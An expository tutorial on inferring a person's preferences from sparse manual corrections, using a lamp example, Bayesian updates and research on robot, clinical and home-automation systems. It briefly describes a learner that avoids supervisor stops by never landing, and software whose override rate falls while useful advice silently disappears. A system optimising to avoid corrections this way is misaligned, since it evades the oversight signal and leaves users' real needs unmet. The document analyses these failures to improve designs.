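# Inferring a person's preferences from occasional manual corrections

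## A system that acts and a person who sometimes corrects it

Many automated systems act on their own, but a person can change what they do. A thermostat sets the heating and a resident turns it up. A robot carries a cup across a table and its owner pushes the arm away from a laptop. A coding agent proposes a command and a programmer refuses it. These are all corrections, meaning manual changes to what the system did or was about to do. Engineers also call them overrides or interventions. A correction fixes the immediate problem, but it is also evidence of what the person wants, so a system that interprets it correctly should need fewer corrections later.

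Inferring preferences from corrections is one branch of the study of learning from human choices. The textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) explains that this field draws on economics, psychology and human-computer interaction. Much of the field uses evidence that somebody set out to collect, but corrections usually come from a person who wants the light changed and isn't trying to teach the system anything.

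### The lamp and its nine corrections

An automatic lamp in a living room, for example, has a controller that chooses the brightness ten times a day, such as when someone comes in or the daylight fades. The controller has a clock and a sensor that can tell roughly whether the person is reading, watching a film or doing something else. About once a week, the person walks over to the dimmer and changes the brightness.

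In two months, the system makes about 600 decisions and the person corrects about nine of them, or roughly one in 70. The person's preferences may well depend on the time of day (say four periods), whether it is a weekday or the weekend, and which of the three activities is under way, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Nine corrections can cover at most nine of these, so at least 15 have none, and about 16 would have none if the corrections fell at random. Collecting an average of five corrections per combination would take 120 weeks, and in that time the person's preferences may have changed, for example because they moved the sofa or bought new glasses.

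The figures are invented, but real people also use such controls rarely. Lashina (2022), a thesis on shared lighting control in offices, reviews field studies in which workers set the light at the start of the day and seldom touched it again. In several of those studies, 25–50% of people chose different levels at different times of day, so a designer cannot just pool all nine corrections into one favourite brightness. Gunay (2016) describes office occupants as seeking comfort with as few control actions as possible. People rarely object to software agents either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts the coding agent shows them.

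### Which mistakes produce a correction

The nine corrections are also a skewed sample. For one to occur, the system has to reach a situation, do something there that the person dislikes, and do it in front of someone who notices and thinks it worth the bother. The chances multiply:

P(correction in a situation) = P(system reaches it) × P(error there) × P(person notices and acts on the error)

Suppose the lamp makes 100 of its 600 decisions on weekday evenings when the person is reading, and gets 10% of them wrong. If the person corrects half of the errors, there are five corrections. Suppose the lamp makes another four decisions on weekend mornings when the person is watching a film, and gets all of them wrong. If the person again corrects half, there are two corrections. A designer who goes by the number of corrections would work on the reading light and leave the film light alone, even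 though the controller gets 90% of the reading decisions right and every film decision wrong.

The first two factors depend on the system itself. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, define the intervention rate as the chance that a supervisor steps in, averaged over the situations and actions that the system's current behaviour produces. When that behaviour changes, so do the situations in the average. A better system therefore receives fewer corrections, and those it still receives come from more unusual situations. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) shows the drop in a driving simulator, with a program as the teacher. Interventions fell quickly once the learner took control, and the teacher then stepped in only at the few points where it had a better action to propose. The rate stayed high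 with a stricter teacher, which intervened whenever the learner's action differed from its own, so a low count can reflect a good learner or a tolerant supervisor.

The last factor depends on the person. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, models someone who takes over only when the expected gain outweighs the physical or mental effort of stepping in. Consistent with this, Lashina's review found that people adjust lights less often when the control is far from the desk. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), who worked with 876 corrections from 120 users in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, point out that a person's decision to step in does not always match the robot's success or failure at its task.

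The skew is partly useful, because corrections occur where the system is weak. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), a study of seven robot manipulation tasks, operators took over only around failures the robot had caused. With an automatic rule for the handovers, this raised the average success rate by 49.1 percentage points. It did better than recording additional complete runs and used about 74% less recorded control time. But a robot's failure to take a peg out of its hole is easy to see, while a lamp that is somewhat too bright may go uncorrected for years.

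### What there is to learn

The controller follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, the lamp's policy might set the brightness to 80% for a film on a weekday evening. Researchers usually assume that the person's corrections reflect a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions according to the person's preferences. This function might score 40% brightness higher than 80% whenever a screen is on.

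A designer who responds to a correction by editing the policy changes one line, while one who infers that glare on a screen bothers the person also changes the weekend lines, rightly or wrongly. A policy that attracts no corrections can still be a bad one. In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor presses stop when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground. The stop rules out the fast descent but leaves open what to do instead. A method that optimised only for avoiding stops learned to keep the lander off the ground altogether.

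Some corrections should not change how the system behaves later. Suppose the controller sets the lamp to 80% at eight on a Tuesday evening, and the person turns it down to 40%. The same movement of the dimmer may express a standing preference, which holds whenever similar circumstances recur, or an exception made for a passing reason, such as a headache or a child asleep on the sofa.

### How much one correction should move a belief

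Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a belief on new evidence. In its odds form, for two hypotheses A and B, it reads:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten.

To fill in the two probabilities one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the noisy-rational model, in which people pick better options more often and slip more easily when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that covers corrections, demonstrations and even switching a robot off. If r is the reward function and c one of the available options, then

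P(person chooses c) = exp(β · r(c)) / sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′

Here exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is the Bradley–Terry model for two options and the multinomial logit model for any finite number. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it assumes the least about the person beyond their settling, on average, for something close enough to the best.

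The Tuesday correction can be used to compare two hypotheses: "dim", that the person likes 40% on weekday evenings, with a reward 2 points higher than for 80%, and "bright", the reverse. The designer initially gives "dim" a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. For simplicity, suppose the person can only leave the lamp at 80% or turn it down to 40%. With β = 1, the chance of turning it down is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 0.88 under "dim" and 0.12 under "bright". The likelihood ratio is about 7.4, so the correction raises the odds of "dim" to 1.85 to 1, a probability of 65%. A second, independent correction of the same kind would raise the probability to 93%, but with nine corrections spread over 24 combinations, few combinations have more than one.

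The result depends on β. At β = 0.5, the same single correction leaves "dim" at 40%. At β = 2, it raises "dim" to 93%, as if the person had corrected the lamp twice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied the choice of β in simulations and with seven volunteers. Setting it too high made the learner overconfident and led it to treat people's mistakes as evidence of their preferences, while setting it too low did much less harm. They recommend that designers without a good estimate err on the low side, which seems right for a lamp that will receive so few corrections.

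No value of β makes the formula describe a person fully, though. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that it describes a failure to pick the best option, not learning, so it doesn't fit a new owner who is still finding out which light suits them. The formula also treats errors as random, but some are systematic. In studies that Lashina reviews, people who started from a low dimmer setting chose lower light levels than people who started from a high one, and were just as satisfied. Any correction of an over-bright lamp might therefore end at a higher level than if the lamp had started dim. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several biases and found that fitting β to the person offset part of the damage from short-sightedness but none of the damage from over-optimism.

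### Other ways to find out

The person could inform the lamp by other means, at a different price.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What it costs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | Sets every level by hand for a week | Constant work | A choice in each situation that came up, ordinary ones included |
| Rating | Scores the lamp's evening from 1 to 10 | A moment's thought and a steady scale | How good that evening was, but not what would have been better |
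| Pairwise comparison | Sees two levels and picks one | Little effort, but an interruption | Which of those two levels is better |
| Correction | Changes the level the lamp has set | A walk to the dimmer, at a moment the person chooses | That the new level beat the lamp's level at that moment |

According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers favour comparisons over ratings because they assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. But a bare choice between two options conveys little information, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes, and Bıyık adds that such light feedback can take many more rounds than demonstrations do.

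How much a correction reveals compared with a demonstration depends on how much feedback the system has. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many candidate reward functions remain after each kind of feedback in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations eliminated the most candidates, because each implies that the chosen path is better than every alternative from the same start. A comparison or a correction, as they model it, supplies only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons eliminated the most because they can rank any two courses of action, followed by corrections, which only compare courses that begin in the same state, and then demonstrations. A system with nine corrections is much closer to the five-piece case. However, the ranking assumes that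 the person chooses carefully. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons overtake demonstrations when people choose very noisily, since a demonstrator has many more ways to go wrong.

Few studies have directly measured how much effort it takes to give this kind of feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared twelve people who answered comparison questions about a robot with twelve others who guided a robot arm by hand to correct what it had learned. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand was 3.8 for the comparison questions and 31.7 for the hand guidance. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of that size. Turning a dimmer takes far less effort than moving a robot arm, and the person does it to change the light, so providing the evidence takes no extra effort. Answering a comparison question,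 by contrast, takes up the person's attention for the controller's benefit.

### The decisions a designer faces

Whoever builds or assesses the lamp has to decide whether the Tuesday correction shows that 40% is ideal, that 80% was too bright, or that someone had a headache. The roughly 590 decisions that the person let stand may count as approval, which would considerably ease the shortage of evidence, but some were made when the room was empty or involved a fault too small to get up for. The designer also has to decide whether a lesson from one Tuesday applies to Wednesdays, weekends or films in daylight. As corrections grow rarer, the designer must choose how quickly the controller should rely less on manual input, and whether it should sometimes ask. Even a lamp that has learned its owner's preferences correctly may still irritate the owner, and an assessor who looks only at the falling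 number of corrections will not find out why.

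## Deciding what a single correction shows

When the person turns the lamp down from 80% to 40% on a Tuesday evening, the safest conclusion is that at that moment they liked 40% better than 80%. On this view a correction is a choice between the new action and the system's own, and the noisy-rational model gives its likelihood:

P(new chosen over old) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(new) − r(old)]))

The formula depends only on the difference in reward. It leaves out the effort of walking to the dimmer, but a designer can include that effort by subtracting a penalty from r(new).

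Suppose a person dims a lamp from 80% to 40%, the reward falls by one point for every ten percentage points between the lamp's level and the person's ideal, and β = 1. If the person's ideal is 40%, the new level scores 0 and the old one −4, so the chance of choosing the new level is 98%. If the ideal is 20%, the scores are −2 and −6, and the chance is again 98%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the correction doesn't help distinguish these two ideals. It counts mainly against ideals of 60% or more. At 60%, the midpoint, the two levels score the same, and above that the old level scores higher.

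A bolder designer would treat the correction as a choice among all the dimmer's positions. If there are six (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%), the chance of stopping at 40% is 76% for someone whose ideal is 40% and 10% for someone whose ideal is 20%. The same correction now favours an ideal of 40% by about 7 to 1. Whether this assumption is justified depends on how the person uses the dimmer. Someone who turns it only until the glare stops bothering them hasn't compared 40% with 20%.

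Wang and Fitzgerald prefer the cautious reading for robots, because a corrected motion may be only an acceptable recovery from the position the robot had reached. They paired users' corrected motions with the motions they replaced, ranked the corrected ones higher, and trained a model on these pairs to score robot behaviour. The model could then infer where the robot was supposed to put the object. It was far more accurate when the pairs compared the two motions point by point (an error of 0.07, where 0 is a perfect match) than when they compared only the averages (0.70).

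Wang and Fitzgerald also used the timing of each correction, assuming that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in. A model trained on this assumption predicted the time left until an intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the one trained on point-by-point comparisons. They have not yet used the scores to control a robot. Timing could also help explain a correction to the lamp. If the person left it at 80% for an hour and got up to dim it only when a film started, the film is a likelier cause than a general dislike of bright light.

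### Reward-rational implicit choice

The general formula from Jeon and colleagues, who call their approach reward-rational implicit choice, covers both readings of the Tuesday correction. The choice is "implicit" because nobody showed the person a list of options, so the designer has to work out what the options were. The designer must also specify the system behaviour that each option corresponds to, because the reward function scores behaviour, not gestures. Jeon and colleagues call this step grounding. The noisy-rational formula then applies to many kinds of feedback, though they do not expect it to fit all of them.

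For a push on a robot arm, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each stands for the motion it would have caused. Jeon and colleagues list a variant, "improvement", with only two options, the robot's motion and the person's better one. The full set of pushes corresponds to the bold reading of the lamp, and the two-option variant to the cautious one. Switching a robot off is also a choice between two options. Switching it off stands for the robot staying where it is for the rest of the task, and doing nothing stands for the motion it was about to carry out.

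The same treatment can change the meaning of feedback that looks straightforward. People praise or scold a robot according to whether it does better or worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a scolding as a preference for the motion the person expected. They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. A person who switches the lamp off at the wall could have used the dimmer, and a controller that takes this into account learns more than that the person preferred off to 80%.

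If several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the designer can multiply their likelihoods, even when they are of different kinds. For example, the designer can easily combine a correction made with a dimmer switch with a spoken complaint or last month's ratings.

The weak point is the list of options, which the designer has to guess. Suppose the dimmer jams and won't go below 40%. People with ideals of 40% and 20% would then each stop at 40% about 86% of the time, so the correction would not help distinguish the two ideals. A controller whose designer assumed six working positions would still favour 40% over 20% by 7 to 1. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

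As β grows without limit, the formula becomes a strict rule that the chosen option is at least as good as every other. Under this rule, a single correction made during a headache would eliminate every hypothesis under which the person prefers 80%, and no later evidence could bring those hypotheses back.

### From a push to a change of weights

Unlike the lamp, which has one setting, a robot's motion has many properties, and a single push can change several of them. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for a robot to learn from such a push while it is still carrying out the task. Robots at the time usually treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way like a spring and then returned to its planned path, so a person who wanted a mug carried lower had to keep pushing until the mug arrived.

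Bajcsy and colleagues describe the task by features, which are measurable properties such as the height of the cup above the table. The reward for a motion is θ · Φ(motion), where Φ lists the total of each feature along the motion and θ lists the features' weights. Each weight expresses how much the person cares about a feature and whether they want more or less of it. The robot starts with wrong weights and updates them as follows.

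1. The robot plans the motion that scores highest under its current weights.
2. The person pushes the arm. The program spreads the effect of the push smoothly along the planned path and treats the resulting path as the motion the person intended.
3. The program adds up each feature along the planned motion and along the intended one.
4. It shifts the weights by the difference: new θ = old θ + α · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)].
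5. The robot plans again with the new weights and continues the task.

For example, suppose the planned motion has a height total of 0.8 and a tilt total of 0.1, and a downward push changes these to 0.5 and 0.2. With α = 1, the weight on height falls by 0.3 and the weight on tilt rises by 0.1. The robot then keeps the cup lower for the rest of the journey, not only where the person pushed.

The rule in step 4 follows from the noisy-rational model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people are more likely to indicate motions with a high reward, but that they also avoid effort, so large departures from the plan are less likely:

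P(intended motion) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(intended) − λ · ‖intended − planned‖²)

Turning this into a true probability would mean adding up over every possible motion, which takes too long while the arm is moving. An approximation around the planned motion replaces the sum and leaves θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] as the only part of the exponent that depends on the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues then add a prior belief that the true weights lie near the initial ones, θ₀, in a bell curve with variance α. After one push, the most probable weights are those that maximise

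θ · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule. The step size α therefore reflects how far off the designer thinks the initial weights could be. But the robot keeps only a best guess of the weights and no record of how certain that guess is, so the hundredth push moves the weights as readily as the first.

Ten people tested the method on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. Their task was to make it hold the cup upright, carry it close to the table or keep it away from a laptop. Compared with an arm that gave way and then returned to its plan, the learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and it moved more like the participants were meant to make it move. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm. They did not find it more predictable.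 One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The experimenters chose the desired motions and showed them to the participants in advance. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known goal by pushing the robot, which is easier than inferring a preference that nobody has stated. All ten participants had technical backgrounds. Bajcsy and colleagues also left open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

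### Updating one feature at a time

In the cup example, the downward push also raised the weight on tilt, so the robot now slightly favours a tilted cup. The person probably never meant that, because it is difficult to push a seven-jointed arm straight down without turning the cup, but the update treats every side effect as intended. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 paper on learning from corrections one feature at a time. In the abstract, which CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reproduces, they start from the observation that real users do not give optimal corrections that isolate what they want to change.

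*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes both versions. The newer one assumes that at any moment the person is trying to change a single feature, so the program updates only the weight on the feature whose total changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, so the weight on tilt stays the same. The person can still correct the tilt a second later with another push. Comparing the changes requires a common scale, so Losey and colleagues normalise the features.

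In simulations, the robot performed identically whether it updated every weight or only one, provided the simulated person pushed perfectly. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person's body, the person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated one.

Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were. When both were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the learned weights closer to the intended ones than updating all of them did. When only the height was wrong, the one-weight version was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants said they less often had to undo something the robot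 had wrongly learned. They did not spend significantly less time correcting the robot or use significantly less force.

Updating only the feature that changed most suits a person who wants to change one thing and disturbs others by accident. But turning the lamp down from 80% to 40% reduces both the glare on the television and the light on a book, and the person cannot change one without the other. The inferred reason for the correction would then depend on how the designer happened to scale the features.

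Sometimes none of the reasons a robot can consider explains a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot estimate how relevant a correction is to the objectives it can represent, and learn little from one that would be a poor way to achieve any of them. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

### Standing preferences and exceptions

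Even a designer who knows exactly which feature the person wanted to change still has to decide whether they will want the same change tomorrow. Suppose the designer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the person has a standing wish for dim light on weekday evenings. A person with that wish turns a bright lamp down on 80% of evenings. A person without it still does so on 20% of evenings, because there are visitors or a film is on. After one correction,

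P(standing wish) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

The person now more likely than not wants the lamp changed permanently, but a designer who made that change would be acting on an exception more than a third of the time.

The next evening the lamp is bright again, and the person, who is in the room, leaves it alone. The chance of that is 20% with the standing wish and 80% without it:

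P(standing wish) = (0.63 × 0.2) / (0.63 × 0.2 + 0.37 × 0.8) = 0.30

The correction multiplied the odds by 4 and the quiet evening divided them by 4, so the probability is back where it started.

Suppose the designer believes that people without the standing wish dim the lamp on only 5% of evenings, when the true figure is 20%. The same correction then raises the probability of the wish to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.87. The likelihood ratio is 16, or 4 × 4, so one correction counts as much as two should. After the quiet evening, the probability is still 0.59. A controller that dims the lamp whenever the wish is more likely than not would go on dimming it, although the correct figures give a 70% chance that the person doesn't want this.

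Designers can easily make this mistake without choosing an exception rate. A plain noisy-rational model can explain a correction that goes against the person's preference only as a random slip. If the two levels differ by 2 points and β = 2, the chance of such a slip is about 2%, and that 2% also has to cover corrections due to visitors. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues advise erring towards a low β, which therefore also gives some crude protection against exceptions, but it weakens every correction equally.

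It is better to find out when exceptions happen. Suppose there are visitors or a film on 23% of evenings, and a person without the standing wish dims the lamp on 70% of those evenings and 5% of the others, for an average of 20%. If the controller detects visitors, a correction raises the probability of a standing wish only from 0.30 to 0.33. If it detects that there are no visitors and no film, the 5% rate applies and the estimate of 0.87 is correct. A sensor that detects the reason for an exception can therefore be more useful than another correction.

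Repeated corrections also help, as long as they have separate causes. On the correct figures, two corrections on different evenings give a probability of 0.87, and three give 0.96. But corrections on three evenings with the same house guest, or three turns of the dimmer within a minute, are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier robot methods for treating connected corrections as independent events.

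When people correct a system in words, they can say how broadly the correction applies. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) turn users' complaints to coding agents into lasting rules, but do not store instructions that concern only the current task. A complaint does not become an active rule if its meaning or scope remains unclear. The researchers tested the system mainly with simulated users and acknowledge that ambiguous corrections may be hard to interpret reliably.

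A correction can recur every evening without reflecting a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from preference as random noise would infer that this person likes smoking. Evans and colleagues built models of people who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs, and inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a person passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café and eats at the doughnut shop in two of three episodes. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model includes it and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the routes fit someone who sets out for the café and gives in on the way.

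Similarly, someone who turns the lamp up at midnight to read one more chapter may regret it in the morning. More corrections of the same kind would only strengthen a simple model's inference that the person wants bright light at midnight. But a designer who allows for temptation needs some evidence of it, such as the routes in the café example. Otherwise, almost any correction could be explained as a lapse.

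### Why clinicians override advice

In medicine, a mistaken inference from a correction can deprive a patient of useful treatment. Clinical software recommends tests and drugs, and clinicians often decide otherwise. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Hospitals and researchers usually treat these overrides as a failure of the software or of the clinician. Singh and colleagues want to learn from them, and distinguish five causes that each call for a different response. Each cause has a rough counterpart in the lamp example.

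| Cause of the override | Clinical example | What the system should update | Counterpart for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a drug, and the chart does not mention it | Its description of the patient's situation | A child is asleep on the sofa |
| Judgement: the clinician has the same information and disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward function | The person likes dim light |
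| Workflow: the clinician agrees but cannot act now | There is no time in this visit to explain a new treatment | Nothing | The person wants 60%, but the dimmer sticks at 40% |
| Protocol: a rule of the institution takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's signature | Its record of the rules that apply | The household keeps the lights low after ten |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug and refers the patient to a specialist | Its estimate of the clinician's skill, possibly with an offer of help | The person doesn't know that turning the shade would remove the glare |

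Only a disagreement in judgement is direct evidence about which action is better. Clinicians do not label their overrides, so the system has to infer the cause. Singh et al. suggest inferring it from the action the clinician took instead, that clinician's past overrides, the decisions of colleagues who received the same advice, and a stated reason if there is one. The system should assign a probability to each cause, since an override may have more than one.

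Singh and colleagues are most concerned about the capability row. Suppose that starting a certain heart-failure drug is the right advice, but 70% of clinicians override it because they do not trust themselves to manage the treatment. A system that counts every override equally will come to rate referral to a specialist as better and stop recommending the drug. They use the term suppression bias for this effect, in which correct but difficult advice disappears because the people who receive it cannot yet carry it out. They expect it to do the most harm with complex treatments, where clinicians have the most to gain from good advice.

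Their remedy is to vary β, the rationality coefficient, with the clinician's skill κ, a number between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine:

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁ · κ

Under Singh and colleagues' formula, decisions by skilled clinicians move the reward function further than decisions by unskilled ones, but this doesn't automatically remove suppression bias. If 70% of clinicians override correct advice and 30% accept it, the minority prevails only if each of its decisions counts more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much as a majority decision. Singh and colleagues leave β₀ and β₁ open, so a designer could follow their formula and still lose the correct advice.

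Estimating skill is harder still, because the system judges clinicians by how closely their decisions match those its current reward function predicts. A clinician who rightly rejects bad advice may therefore look unskilled and lose influence over the recommendation that needs changing. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and propose checking it against patient outcomes. If the actions the system favours are associated with worse outcomes, the designers should reject the learned model and start again. This check requires careful causal analysis, because patients whose clinicians override the advice may have been sicker to begin with. It also works poorly for slow decline, which insurance claims and health records often miss.

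Giving more weight to skilled clinicians can also spread their shared habits, for example when all of them trained in the same region. Singh and colleagues name other risks that their method does not remove, including that some clinicians accept nearly everything without judging it.

The paper proposes a framework but doesn't validate it, though Singh and colleagues say validation is under way. They developed the framework while working on a single live deployment, from which they report no results, and the 70% figure is only illustrative. They also work for Altitude, a company in the field that has an interest in clinicians' overrides being seen as valuable data. The classification is still useful without the rest of the framework, because a designer can ask which of the five causes applies before changing anything.

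Once the software stops recommending the drug, that advice is hard to recover because clinicians have nothing to override. The override rate falls, so the system appears to be doing well while some patients go without a treatment they need. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally showing low-ranked advice and tracking what the system no longer recommends.

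## Learning from the times when no correction came

In two months, the person corrects the lamp nine times and leaves about 590 of its decisions alone. A decision that the person could have corrected but did not is a silence. Silences outnumber corrections by about 65 to 1, so even weak evidence from each silence could add up.

Some designers discard silences, and some count them as approval. Others model when people step in and use the model to calculate how much evidence a silence provides. The earlier comparison of the reading and film lights shows how much the choice matters. The person corrected five of the 100 reading-light decisions, and 90 of the 95 silences followed good decisions. All four film-light decisions were wrong, and two of them met with silence. Discarding silences loses 90 valid examples of good reading light. Counting them as approval is right for about 95% of the reading-light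 silences but for neither of the two film-light silences.

### Discarding the silences

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. Its usual weakness is that a small error takes the learner into a situation the expert never entered, where it has no example to copy and so makes a larger error. An older method, DAgger, lets the learner steer part of the time and has the expert give the right action for every situation the learner reaches. People find it hard to choose these actions because the vehicle responds to them late or not at all.

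*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to intervene (HG stands for human-gated). The learner drives until the person judges that the situation is no longer safe. The person then takes sole control of the vehicle, steers it back to safety and returns control to the learner. The program records the person's actions during these recoveries, adds them to its training examples and retrains the learner. It keeps no data from the stretches when the learner drove undisturbed.

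A good reason to leave out periods without corrections is that they contain only the learner's own actions. A program trained to copy those actions learns to repeat them whether they were good or bad.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each learner started from 10,000 recorded expert actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, possibly because the car's delayed responses made the expert's steering worse. They also used the timing of takeovers, though only to assess the finished learner. They trained several neural networks on the same examples, measured how much the networks' outputs disagreed at each takeover, and averaged the last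 quarter of these measurements. When disagreement exceeds that average, the learner is probably unsafe.

They warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react. It can also fail when the person makes no mistakes. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with a fork in the road. The right branch is fine, but the left leads to a bad place, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger trains only on that demonstration, so a learner has zero training error whether it turns right or turns left every time and then copies the recovery perfectly. Training therefore doesn't favour the right branch, and the expert may have to keep rescuing the car forever.

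A lamp trained this way would learn to set 40% in circumstances like Tuesday's. It might also start to dim the reading light, because its training data would include none of the 90 good decisions that could have prevented this.

### Counting silence as comfort in the Adaptive House

Twenty years before HG-DAgger, a controller in a renovated schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, used silence to find out how dim the lights could be. Mozer (1998), in *The Neural Network House*, describes this building, also known as the Adaptive House, and its control system, ACHE (adaptive control of home environments). ACHE had to keep the inhabitants comfortable and save energy. Either aim is easy on its own, as Mozer points out, since a house can stay at 70°F all day or leave everything switched off. To balance the two, ACHE tried to minimise the long-run average of

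discomfort cost + energy cost

with both costs in dollars. Gas and electricity already have prices. For discomfort, Mozer used manual control as the measure. When an inhabitant overrode a setting, ACHE counted a discomfort cost against it, using what Mozer called a "misery-to-dollars" conversion factor. Mozer explored two ways to set this factor. One was to estimate the productivity that inhabitants lose when the system ignores their wishes. The other was to adjust the factor over several months according to how much they were willing to pay for energy.

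A setting that nobody touched had no discomfort cost, so ACHE counted only its energy cost. For example, the lighting controller left the light off when someone first entered a room. If the person switched it on, the controller learned that darkness had a higher cost than some light, and it chose the lowest intensity next time. If the person turned that up, it chose a higher level the time after. It found an acceptable level within three or four visits. It then occasionally tried a lower level than the one it estimated was best. If nobody corrected it, the controller revised the cost of the lower level, which eventually became its new choice.

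Suppose the person with the living-room lamp likes 40% for a film but would not get up to change anything between 10% and 70%. An evening at full brightness costs one cent in electricity, and the designer prices a correction at 20 cents. The 40% setting then costs 0.4 cents and the 10% setting 0.1 cents, because the person corrects neither. Complete darkness costs 20 cents, because the person always corrects it. A controller like ACHE would eventually settle at 10%, the dimmest level the person tolerates.

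Mozer intended this, since the aim was to find the lowest acceptable intensity. But if silence counts as approval, every level from 10% to 70% is equally acceptable, so the choice between them depends on whatever else the designer has put into the objective. In ACHE that was energy. With a different second objective, such as longer bulb life or a brighter picture for a security camera, the same silences would lead to a different level.

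The designer also has to put roughly the right price on discomfort. If the designer valued a correction at 0.05 cents, darkness would be the cheapest option, and the controller would leave the person in the dark every evening until they corrected it.

Mozer and colleagues simulated the heating controller with real occupancy data, and ACHE had a lower total cost than three alternatives across a range of prices for discomfort. That total included discomfort costs that the simulation assigned, so the result doesn't show how comfortable people would have been. The lighting controller did run in the house, and Mozer describes how it typically behaved but reports no measure of the inhabitants' satisfaction.

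### Finding the boundary of what is good enough

Spencer and colleagues wanted a robot to learn from silences without treating them as proof that its actions were the best available. They had argued in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2020), an earlier version of their work, that an expert's decision not to intervene also carries information about the robot's situation, its action or both. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the expert has a good-enough region, the set of situations and actions they would leave alone. The robot may act differently from the expert inside this region, and the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. For the lamp during a film, the region runs from 10% to 70%.

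EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Lower scores are better, so the robot always picks the action with the lowest one. The record of who was in control and when places three constraints on the score.

1. Good enough: while the robot drives and the expert does nothing, the robot's actions must score no higher than a threshold B, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
2. Bad: in a short stretch just before a takeover, the robot's actions must score above the threshold, so Q(s, a) > B.
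3. Imitate the recovery: while the expert drives, the expert's action must score lower than every alternative a′ in the same situation, so Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′).

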